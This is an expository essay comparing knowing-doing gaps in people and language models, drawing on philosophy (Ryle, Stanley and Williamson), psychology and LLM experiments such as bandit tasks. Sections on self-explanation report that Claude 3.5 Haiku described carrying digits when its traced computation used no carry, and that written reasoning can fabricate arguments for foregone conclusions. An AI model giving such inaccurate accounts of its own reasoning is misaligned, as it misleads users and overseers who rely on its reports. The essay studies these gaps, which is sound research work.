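High precision can be misleading, however. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, an observer who knows the subject can predict 90% of its answers without reading any explanations, just by expecting it to be right. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy to 91%, they deserve credit for only one percentage point. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by having observers predict in two phases to test whether the explanations improve their predictions. The observers included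 both people and language models.

An explanation can also seem right to people without describing what the model did. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked three small models to classify texts and then quote the words that had mattered. The quotations correlated well with human judgements but did not always describe the model's decision process accurately. The models also proposed changes to the text that were meant to alter their classification. Many of these changes worked, though each needed checking. This second type of explanation is more useful because anyone can test it by making the change and running the model again.

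*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that a program produces an explanation by running again with a request for one in the prompt. This is a reason for general doubt, because the explanation is not a record of the earlier computation. It may still be accurate, since a person who explains a decision afterwards is also doing something new and can get it right. Each explanation has to be checked individually, and researchers have done this for one simple sum.

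### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a simplified stand-in for the network out of "features", components that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

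Researchers found that a language model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other determined only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these lead to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the trace showed no carrying. The description was partly right, since the model appears to have memorised sums of single digits, as many people have.

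Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers to make its answers more accurate, so the explanation didn't have to match the method. Similarly, in VanLehn's account of subtraction, a child can learn the explanation from the teacher and the procedure from worked examples.

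By the measures in earlier sections, the model has no gap here, because it described a correct method and got the right answer. The difference between its explanation and its actual computation would matter when it made mistakes. A person who believed the explanation would expect errors such as 85, from a forgotten carry. The approximate path could also produce 105 if the estimate was too high, which a teacher looking for a carrying mistake would struggle to explain.

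The stand-in copies the network imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they did test part of their account in the model itself. When the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9 changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. This supports their account of the path for last digits. One sum is enough to show that a model's description of its method may be wrong, but not to estimate how often this happens.

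The question was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. A person who worked out 36 + 60 − 1 in her head might also describe carrying, because that is how she learned to show her working. Ylikoski makes the related point that people's sense of understanding something doesn't give them direct access to the knowledge behind it. A fair comparison would require asking people the same question and finding independent evidence of their method, such as whether they take longer on sums that need a carry.

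In this example, the model gave its answer before any explanation. When a model writes out its steps first, the steps can affect the answer, so the written reasoning is more likely to be accurate, though it still may not be. Anthropic suggests that a model may sometimes be "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion", and Lindsey and colleagues say that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model.

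### Testing a model for the illusion

Experimenters could use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure on a model with few changes. They would ask the model to rate its understanding of something, explain it, and rate its understanding again, and they would repeat this sequence many times. They would need different controls, however, because a request to explain something and then reconsider may resemble conversations in the training data in which someone turned out to be wrong. The model's rating could fall for that reason alone. Asking for a second rating without an explanation, or after the model copies out someone else's, would show how much of the fall was due to explaining.

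Lawson's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on ratings falling. An experimenter can compare first ratings with scores on diagnostic questions, for both models and people. If a model rates its understanding of both locks and sewing machines as 6 but can answer questions only about locks, its ratings are a poor guide to its knowledge, whether or not they change later.

Good explanations of locks and zips are common in the text that models learn from, so a model that rates its understanding of them highly may be accurate. A useful test would include mechanisms that are rarely described in writing, and diagnostic questions that a memorised explanation does not answer.

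## Is knowing how a different kind of knowledge from knowing that?

Many people in Lawson's study could ride a bicycle but drew one that couldn't steer. Many physics students can recite Newton's third law but misjudge the collision between the truck and the car. Philosophers call knowledge of a fact knowing-that, and knowledge of how to do something knowing-how. If these are separate kinds of knowledge, neither failure is surprising, because a person can have one without the other. If knowing-how is knowledge of facts, a student who states the right fact and then fails must be missing some other fact, and we should be able to say which.

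### Ryle's chess player

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule or fact and then act on it. He called its supporters intellectualists. In one of his examples, a chess player teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them, but he may still play badly. The right tip may not occur to him when he needs it. If it does, he may not see that it applies, or how to follow it.

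More facts wouldn't necessarily help. Ryle uses a puzzle borrowed from Lewis Carroll to show that no collection of facts can guarantee that someone will use them. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too, and still doesn't see it. In the same way, a physics student might accept that interacting objects exert equal forces, and that the truck and the car are interacting, but still answer that the truck pushes harder. If someone told her that the conclusion follows, she might accept that as well and still not use it. In practice, telling students this would probably help some of them, just as a hint helped most of Gick and Holyoak's participants.

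Ryle is less clear about whether the chess player knows the tips. He rejects the excuse that the player doesn't "really" know them, but later in the lecture he makes a similar remark himself. He describes someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley. Ryle thinks we would say that this person no longer knows the distance, and he contrasts "museum-possession" of knowledge with "workshop-possession". The two passages are compatible if the person lacks a skill and not a further fact. On this view, a student who recites the third law but misjudges the collision may have only museum-possession of the law.

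Ryle thought that people can be told facts but have to be trained in methods. He distinguished training, which teaches people to judge and correct their own performance, from drill, which produces habits. Solving many standard problems may be closer to drill, so Kim and Pak's students, who still had conceptual difficulties after years of practice problems, may not be evidence against him. Arguing about answers, as students did in Mazur's classes, may be closer to training.

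### The regress

Ryle's best-known argument is that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about its exact form. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* uses three assumptions:

- **A.** Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
- **B.** Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
- **C.** To use her knowledge of a fact, a person must consider that fact.

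Suppose a chess player makes a move.

1. By A, she uses her knowledge of how to make it.
2. By B, this is knowledge of some fact.
3. By C, she must consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is also something she does, so by A she uses her knowledge of how to consider it.
5. By B and C, she must consider a second fact, which requires considering a third, and so on without end.

If all three assumptions were true, she could never make the move. Ryle blamed B, but critics usually reject C. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without thinking about it. Critics also limit A to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Step 4 also fails if people can consider a fact without intending to, as a driver may when she brakes at a red light.

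These replies stop the regress as stated, but they may concede the point Ryle cared about most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he was denying that intelligent action needs separate inner acts of grasping truths. Ginet's example supports him on this.

Weatherson's 2017 version of the regress argument doesn't depend on intentional actions. A chess player may pick the appropriate tip without deliberating, and picking well is still intelligent. If every intelligent performance requires knowing-how, and knowing-how is knowledge of facts, she needs to know a further fact to pick the tip, and the regress starts again. Stanley proposed in a 2011 book that automatic mechanisms can end such a regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this proposal can't adequately account for skilled action. Stanley's proposal also does little to explain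 knowing–doing gaps, because the poor player fails to get from the tip to the move.

### Knowing a way to do it

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived the view that Ryle had attacked. Part of their argument is about language. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. They argue that knowing how to swim is similarly knowing a fact that answers the question of how one could swim oneself. In simplified form, their account is:

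A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it, and they think of that way under a practical mode of presentation.

Without the last condition, the account would imply that swimming is easier to learn than it is. An instructor could point to a swimmer and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner would then know a true answer to the question, but might still be unable to swim.

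A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose a woman sees someone with a torn coat in a mirror and doesn't realise she is looking at herself. She knows something about herself, but not in a way that would make her reach for the tear. Likewise, a beginner watching a swimmer thinks of the stroke as something the swimmer is doing. A person who knows how to swim thinks of the stroke practically, in a way that can guide her own movements.

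Critics find this idea obscure or circular. John Koethe worries that "practical" presupposes the knowing-how that the account was supposed to explain. Another objection is that if thinking of a stroke practically requires the ability to swim, the ability seems to explain the knowing-how, as many of Ryle's followers would say. If it doesn't, someone could meet the condition and still be unable to swim. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes can't solve the problem.

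Stanley later considered doing without them. "That is how you could swim" can mean that you could swim that way now or that you could after training, and he suggested that knowing how to swim requires knowing the fact in the first sense. Glick has a counterexample to this too. A skilled swimmer loses her memory of how to swim, but her body is unchanged. She then watches a recording of herself and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She now knows the fact Stanley requires, but she still doesn't know how to swim and would drown if she tried.

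Pavese, another intellectualist, clarifies the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that the system can already carry out. Representing a task practically means representing it through such instructions, so anyone who does so can perform the task. The idea fits the subtraction bugs well, because a child may be able to follow the instruction "borrow from the next column" when the next digit is 5 but not when it is 0. In that case, she can repeat the whole rule and still lack a practical representation of subtraction.

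This answers the charge of obscurity better than the charge that it reintroduces ability, since Pavese openly accepts the connection with ability. It also brings the two sides closer. Both can say that the student who misjudges the collision doesn't know how to apply the third law, unless she made a slip. They disagree about whether she lacks a skill or knowledge of a fact represented in a practical way.

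Intellectualism doesn't support Mancoridis and colleagues' premise that people who can define a concept will use it correctly. Newton's third law is a fact about forces. For an intellectualist, a student who knows how to apply the law must know a different fact, about a way of working out forces, such as drawing each vehicle separately and matching up the pushes. She can state the law perfectly without knowing this. So neither intellectualists nor their opponents have a reason to expect the human conditional gap to be zero.

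Success and failure on a task are also imperfect evidence of knowing-how. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play, though some philosophers would say that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the means to use it. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie reliably annoys Joe without knowing how to. She thinks that her smoking annoys him, but he is actually annoyed by the way she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet whenever she smokes. Students who choose the right answer on the Force Concept Inventory for a wrong reason are in a similar position.

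### Learning without remembering

Amnesia seems to offer a more direct test of whether the two kinds of knowledge are separate. In 1953, a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a 27-year-old man known as H.M. by removing parts of his brain, including the hippocampus. Afterwards, H.M. still remembered much of his earlier life and did as well as before on intelligence tests, but he could keep new facts in mind for only seconds or minutes.

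Bzdak's *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* describes what H.M. could still learn. In one task, he traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He became faster and more accurate over three days, although he didn't remember doing it before. In a maze that he explored by touch, he never learned the sequence of turns, but his times improved over 80 attempts. Other patients with similar amnesia had similar results.

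Neal Cohen and Larry Squire appealed to Ryle's distinction when they discussed such findings in 1980. Squire (2020), in *Larry R. Squire*, recounts that their early work together led to a distinction between declarative memory, which involves conscious awareness, and nondeclarative memory, which does not. In their view, the two depend on different brain systems. Nondeclarative memory includes memory for skills, often called procedural memory. Squire and Zola (1996), in *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, also include less physical kinds of learning, such as learning to classify things and learning artificial grammars.

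Bzdak considers H.M. a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson. H.M. knew how to keep a stylus on a moving target, but he didn't know that any particular way was a way for him to do it. Intellectualists reply that he needed verbal instructions before each session, so knowledge of facts was part of his knowing-how. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why he improved. If he got the same instructions every time, he must have improved because of something else he retained.

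Intellectualists can also say that H.M. retained knowledge of facts that he couldn't put into words. Bzdak answers that people normally agree with their unspoken beliefs once someone states them, whereas H.M. would deny ever having seen the task. But he could deny having practised and still know how to move the stylus. Pavese counts the representations that control such movements as practical representations, even though they don't involve concepts. The two sides mostly agree about what H.M. could do but disagree about what counts as knowing a fact, and more experiments with amnesic patients may not settle that disagreement.

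H.M.'s case is also the reverse of a typical knowing–doing gap, because he could do things he couldn't describe. It shows that practice can improve performance without adding to what a person can state. But it doesn't show that the law a student recites and her judgment about the truck come from separate memory systems, and she can explain her wrong answer in words.

A later case further complicates the division. Lab Manager's *How a Woman with Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes an artist who had lost most of her declarative memory, including much of what she once knew about art. Yet when researchers asked her how to paint a watercolour, she explained it fluently and in detail. They concluded that declarative knowledge connected with a skill differs from other declarative knowledge. If so, people with amnesia may sometimes keep both a skill and the ability to explain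 it.

### Saying one thing and believing another

Ryle and his critics mostly ask what a person knows, but a person who states a principle may only partly believe it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and their good comments surprise her more than other students' do.

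Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a cluster of tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. Juliet has some of the tendencies that go with believing in equality but lacks others, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in it or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Whether we call the computer stable depends on what we want to use it for, and to describe it carefully we would say when it crashes.

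Schwitzgebel contrasts this with four other views, on which the physics student would believe what she recites, believe what her answer about the truck implies, switch between the two beliefs, or hold both at once. Tamar Gendler, who defends the first view, attributes conflicting behaviour to automatic responses that she calls "aliefs". This explanation fits another of Schwitzgebel's characters, a driver who reads that a bridge has closed and absent-mindedly heads for it the next day. It fits many physics students less well, because Halloun and Hestenes's interviews suggest that most of their wrong answers are settled beliefs.

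More recently, Rowbottom has defended the view that beliefs switch, arguing in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that a person's confidence in a claim may be highly sensitive to context. That would fit a student whose answers depend on whether a question looks like one from a physics lesson. Schwitzgebel could describe the same student without saying that her belief comes and goes. Either description needs to specify the situations in which she gives each answer.

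### An access table for the student

Elga and Rayo (2019) point out in *Fragmentation and information access* that a telephone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same information, but only the second lets someone find the owner of a number quickly. People's memories can work similarly. For example, Jack can immediately say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H.

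Sometimes a person has conflicting information for different tasks. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she is confused about the beard isn't enough, because the same would be true of a witness who did the opposite. They therefore use an access table, which lists what information a person can use immediately in each situation. One for the physics student might look like this:

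| Situation | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks her to state Newton's third law | Two interacting objects exert equal and opposite forces |
| Someone asks which vehicle pushes harder in a collision | The heavier vehicle pushes harder |

Another student might have the same first row but no relevant information in the second, like Jack when he hears the apartment number. If she guessed wrong, she would add as much to the conditional gap as the first student, but she would have no rival belief to overcome. The student who asked Mazur whether to answer as taught or according to their own thinking seems to have been aware of having two rows.

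Filling in the table takes judgment. If the first student has only memorised a sentence, the first row should say that those are the words the teacher wants, which is information about an exam, not about forces. Asking her to put the law in her own words would help show which entry is right. It is also unclear how many rows to use. A table with a separate row for every question would only list her answers. Elga and Rayo recommend balancing accounting for as much behaviour as possible with keeping the description systematic. Describing a student who applies the dominance principle everywhere would take few rows, while describing diSessa's students, who treated a yo-yo and a block differently, would take more.

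The same format can describe skills. Competent cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but when they explain how to turn right, most say they steer right. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing-that and knowing-how may depend on which sort of action the information is available for. This is compatible with Stanley and Williamson's account, since having information under a practical mode of presentation could mean having it available for certain actions. A researcher can therefore describe a gap without first deciding who is right about knowing-how.

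An access table doesn't explain why information is available in one situation but not another, and Elga and Rayo don't intend it to. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes failing to notice that a chess move allows an easy checkmate as a problem of access, not ignorance. He considers the idea that the mind stores information in separate fragments promising but still a crude simplification. More than storage may be involved, since Ryle's pupil has every premise in front of him and still can't draw the conclusion.

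A hint, like the one about the fortress story, would show whether the physics student had merely failed to think of the third law. If she still chose the truck with the law printed above the question, she might not know how to apply it to the collision, or she might trust her own idea of the collision as a struggle more than the law she has learned.

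## Why do people and models state a rule and then act against it?

If a student says the truck exerts more force in a collision even with Newton's third law printed above the question, the student hasn't simply failed to think of the law. Psychologists have studied simpler cases where people can state a rule at about the time they break it.

### Sorting cards by the old rule

In 1996, Zelazo, Frye and Rapus described an example of this in three-year-olds. The children sorted cards showing simple objects in one colour, such as a red truck or a blue star. They could easily sort by colour or by shape. But when the experimenter asked them to switch from colour to shape, most kept sorting by colour, even though they could still point to where the trucks and stars should go. The same thing happened when shape came first. Most children can switch by the age of four or five.

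Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter announces the change and may repeat the rules before a child sorts a card. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules*, Zelazo thinks three-year-olds can form both rules but not a higher rule for choosing between them. *The development of executive function in early childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reports nine experiments that tested predictions of this theory.

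However, answering the question may also be easier than sorting the cards, because "Where do the trucks go?" mentions only shape, while a card with a red truck also has a colour that matches the other pile. The children who fail may also know the new rule less firmly. Even in a version of the task designed to remove every source of conflict, children who switched answered questions about the rules faster than children who didn't. A statement task that records only whether answers are right would miss this difference.

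### Goal neglect and habit

Adults can understand a task requirement but disregard it, which Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) call goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. Researchers had seen this in patients with major frontal lobe damage, but it also occurs in healthy people. In extreme cases, a person does a whole task wrong and then recalls the rules correctly.

Being able to recall a rule after a task doesn't show that it was in mind during the task. Someone who forgets to stop at a shop on her way home can still say, once home, what she had planned to buy. A reminder just before she reached the shop would probably have helped her, whereas reminders do little for most three-year-olds in the card-sorting task.

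In other cases, the rule is in mind but a stronger response competes with it. Miller and Cohen (2001) give the example of naming the colour of the letters when the word GREEN is written in red. The correct answer is "red", but adults have such a strong tendency to read words that "green" comes to mind too. Someone who blurts out "green" may still remember the instruction.

### Practice without explanation

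People may also know what they are supposed to achieve but lack the skill to do it. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people control computer-simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction could improve their answers without improving their control, which would widen a knowing–doing gap.

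In a later review, Dienes and Berry (1997) say that people can learn to keep such a system at a target level without being able to explain in their own words how they do it. Some experiments even found that people who controlled a system better answered fewer questions about it correctly. Researchers took this as a sign of two competing ways of learning, but a simpler explanation is that good controllers keep the system near its target and so see less of how it behaves at other levels. Two later experiments supported this explanation. A difference between the task and question scores therefore means little unless the questions cover the knowledge that the task requires.

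### Do ethics professors follow their own advice?

A person may also know a rule, remember it and be able to follow it, but not want to. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight issues, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter attitudes, but a 2011 draft of the paper reports that they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. Schwitzgebel and Rust's overview of their research, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, adds that ethicists were neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the attitudes they expressed.

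Unwillingness plausibly explains some of these gaps. A professor who condemns eating meat and orders a steak has probably not forgotten her view, and she needs no special skill to order something else. Unwillingness is a less convincing explanation for unanswered emails from students. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of such emails answered only 64.3% of the ones researchers sent as a check. Someone who believes she answers nearly everything is probably not ignoring students on purpose. She may have missed the emails or meant to reply later. The survey shows that attitudes and behaviour differ, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to unwillingness.

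### Telling the causes apart

Each of the four causes suggests a different way to remove the failure:

| Cause | Human example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't come to mind | Goal neglect | A reminder at the moment of action |
| A habit wins | Sorting by the old rule | A similar task that doesn't trigger the habit |
| The skill is missing | Controlling a system after instruction alone | Practice with feedback |
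| The person doesn't want to comply | Eating meat while condemning it | A better reason to comply, such as a reward |

These tests are imperfect because the causes can combine. A three-year-old may fall back on the old rule because she holds the new one too weakly in memory. A reward may also make someone pay more attention, so an improvement doesn't prove that they were unwilling before. The table still gives a way to judge what experiments on models can show.

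### A model that ignores its own calculation

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested models on multi-armed bandit problems. The prompt describes a room with coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward around that button's fixed but unknown average. To collect as much as possible in 50 presses, the player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

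A standard way to do this is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each button a value and picks the highest:

value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons she has rarely tried. An untried button has n = 0, and the rule treats its value as infinite, so she tries every button once before she repeats any.

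Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write down the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games, making 3,200 decisions in total. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated value really had the highest value. They called a choice optimal if the model picked that button, and greedy if it instead picked the best of the buttons it had already tried. The table shows the percentage of all decisions in each category, as reported in the 2026 version of the paper.

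| | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Reasoning wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The reasoning was correct in 90.3% of decisions, and 68.7% of decisions combined correct reasoning with a choice that was not optimal. The conditional gap, meaning the share of correctly reasoned decisions where the choice was not optimal, is therefore 68.7/90.3, or 76%. The paper puts correct reasoning at 87%, which doesn't match its table, but using that figure would change the gap by only about one point.

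This gap is large, but the 3,200 decisions were not separate chances to fail. Once the model has tried every button, choosing the best one it has tried counts as optimal because that button is also the best overall. Every greedy error must therefore have happened while some button was still untried. A player who followed the rule would try all ten buttons in the first ten presses, but a player who avoids new buttons can repeat the same mistake at every step. The reasoning was also easy to get right in these situations, since seeing that an infinite value is the highest takes no arithmetic.

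The paper's example of a reply suggests that the failure can come before the action. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and the others infinity. Blue should have been 1.58, but this error didn't matter because the untried buttons still had the highest values. The model then wrote that green had the highest value, and chose green. Its action agreed with this conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted its calculation, so the gap in this case is also a form of incoherence.

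### Which cause fits the model?

A person may act against a rule because they have forgotten it, but the model had just written the rule out, so it was still in the prompt. It is also unlikely that the model was generally bad at choosing buttons, because when Schmied and colleagues had it try every button at the start of a game, it did almost as well as the UCB rule.

Something like a habit is a better explanation. In a separate test, the researchers filled the history with repetitions of one button. The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another had paid better. This resembles the three-year-olds who kept sorting by the old rule. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it strongly favoured the best-paying button it had seen. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on text. The prompts may have contributed,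 since each ended by asking what the model would "predict" next, which could encourage it to continue the pattern.

Their experiment can't rule out unwillingness, because it didn't vary the model's reasons to comply. It is also unclear what unwillingness would mean for a model. One practical test would be whether the model follows the rule when the prompt adds a penalty for breaking it. In the example, the model did give the excuse that green's value was "high enough to warrant another try", but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 showed.

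### What training changes

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on bandits with reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Both models earned more after training. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40% of them in a game before training and about 52% afterwards. Adding a bonus for each new button tried during training raised the share to about 70%.

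The paper's summary says that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model before reinforcement learning, and the 2025 version doesn't report the same measurement for the trained models. Trying more buttons should reduce greedy errors, but the conditional gap also depends on how often the reasoning is correct. The 2026 version adds that improving performance in this way is not a complete solution.

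Training on examples worked even better. After training on examples of the UCB rule's choices, the 2B model did about as well as the rule itself, whether or not the examples included the calculations. A model trained on the choices alone is in much the same position as Berry and Broadbent's participants after practice. The study did not test whether such a model also became better at explaining the rule.

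### Longer games

The bandit experiment built on earlier reports of knowing–doing gaps in games. *BALROG* (2024) tested models on six games and found that they often could not use knowledge they had. The games range from BabyAI, in which the player navigates a simple grid, to NetHack, a text-based dungeon game that can take people years to master. Models did reasonably well on the easier games but were very far from solving NetHack.

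A failure in NetHack could have any of the four causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that it is hard to tell which of a player's many earlier actions led to success or failure. A model might state a sound principle when asked, then fail to recall it hundreds of moves later, or recall it but lack the skill to make a plan that follows it. Scores also fell when the models saw images of the game, so some bad moves may have come from misreading the screen. The games are closer to real work than the bandit tasks are, but it is harder to tell why a model failed at them. The scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

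### Words and hypothetical deeds

In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. Each pair had a "word" question about an opinion, a value or a fact, and a matching "deed" question in which the model had to choose what to do in a described situation. In one pair, the model had to say whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate, and then choose which activity it would organise as a counsellor at a summer camp. GPT-4 wrote most of the deed questions, and graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

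A model was consistent on a pair if it chose matching options. Random answers would be consistent half the time. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 76%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 66% and Llama-2-7B-Chat 49%.

Some of the mismatches are not obviously inconsistent. A counsellor can believe that children should learn to co-operate and still run an obstacle race one afternoon. The 101 pairs on economic theory are a better test because they have right answers. In one pair, the model had to say whether GDP, a measure of a country's output, counts final or intermediate goods, and then whether to count the tyres on a new car separately. GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 79% of these pairs. Subtracting that figure from 100% still doesn't give the conditional gap, because a model that got both questions wrong would count as consistent.

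Xu and colleagues also conclude that training models to follow instructions made the inconsistency worse, but this depends on how they measure inconsistency. The answers became more consistent in three of the five models they tested before and after such training. In all five, however, the probabilities that a model gave to the options in the two questions became less similar. Before training, the probabilities were often very similar but the answers still conflicted, which can happen when a model has no strong preference. If it gives each option a probability of about 50% on both questions, its answers will disagree about half the time by chance. None of the four causes explains that kind of disagreement, because the model has no settled rule to break.

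The study gives some evidence that the other mismatches are not simply failures of retrieval. Asking models to reflect on their beliefs before choosing an action did not solve the problem. Training a model to change what it says also had weak and unpredictable effects on what it does, and vice versa. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the knowledge behind a model's words is stored separately from the knowledge behind its actions. VanLehn's account of how children learn subtraction would predict something similar.

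### Choosing an answer is not acting

The "deeds" in Xu and colleagues' study are still answers, because the model only picks option A or option B in a scenario about a summer camp that doesn't exist. Some newer work has the same problem. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), whose subtitle contrasts "convergent morality" with "divergent action", uses Reddit posts and possible actions written by GPT and Qwen models.

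The Chinese doctors who did much better on hypothetical cases than with standardized patients show how much the difference between answering a question and acting can matter for people. A hypothetical question points out what is important, limits the options and takes little effort to answer well. In a clinic, the doctor has to notice the relevant symptoms, think of the test and take the time to order it, so habit, forgetfulness and unwillingness are more likely to affect what she does.

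The difference between stating a rule and acting on it is less obvious for a language model because its actions are also text. In the bandit games, the model acted by writing the name of a button. That counted as an action because a program then pressed the button and added the reward to the next prompt. The model's earlier choices therefore shaped its later prompts, and a history full of green presses may have made another green press more likely. A single question about what the model would do with an untried button could not have revealed such an effect.

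Asking a model what it would do is still useful if the experimenter also observes what it does. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed*, Shi, Li and colleagues ask models how they would respond if an input changed, to test whether they follow their own claims. An agent experiment could do the same by asking a model what it would do at a certain point in a game, then placing it there several times. If the model said it would try a new button but pressed green every time, its prediction would be wrong. If it predicted it would press green despite the rule, and did, it would have described its own behaviour correctly, and the experimenter could ask what would make it follow the rule.

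## How can the gaps of people and models be compared fairly?

An experimenter can find a gap in a model by asking it to state a rule and then checking whether it follows the rule. Telling whether the gap is unusual is harder and requires a matched comparison, which gives people and models the same paired tasks under equivalent conditions and scores them the same way. Psychologists who compare adults with infants or animals have long known that equivalent conditions need not be identical.

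*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses babies to show why a fair comparison must allow for limitations on performance. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. When researchers show them objects, they stare longer at one that floats than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Allowing for a limitation can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so his vocal tract can't have been the only obstacle.

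Firestone thinks machines should be tested with the same care. An experimenter can impose a human limitation on the machine, impose a machine's limitation on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition programs have labelled some meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or other familiar objects. People would not normally describe the patterns that way, but the programs could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people picked the same labels as the programs more often than they would have by chance.

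### Matching the conditions

Instructions are probably the easiest condition to match. A student who has just taken a physics course knows that she can usually ignore air resistance, while a model may need an explicit instruction. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the usual principles for experiments on people, including neutral wording, worked examples and comprehension questions. People and models should get the same instructions and the same comprehension questions, which should cover the task without giving away the principle being tested. The paper also notes that models sometimes decline to take part. These refusals should be recorded separately, because they don't show whether the model can apply the principle.

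Practice and time are harder to handle fairly. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) showed people a sentence, one word every half-second, then gave them five seconds to answer a question about it. Late answers counted as wrong. Each person did two practice items and only one real item, so that tiredness and learning wouldn't affect the results. That design suits a study of how people understand a sentence on first reading, but in a study of knowing–doing gaps, a five-second limit would probably make people look worse at using what they know.

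There is also no agreed way to convert seconds of human thought into tokens of a model's reasoning. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) had a similar problem because it measured response times and accuracy in people but probabilities in models, so it compared the direction and shape of effects, not their size. An experimenter could test both groups under pressure, with a short time limit for people and an immediate answer from the model, then test them again with as much time or reasoning as they want, and compare how much each group's gap changes.

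Memory aids can differ between people and models without anyone noticing, so both groups should have the same access to notes, calculators and the internet. A model that states a law and applies it in the same conversation still has its statement in the prompt, so people should also be able to see what they wrote. If the model starts a new conversation for each task, people should do the tasks on separate days. Stating the law may also remind someone to use it, so half of each group should do the application task first.

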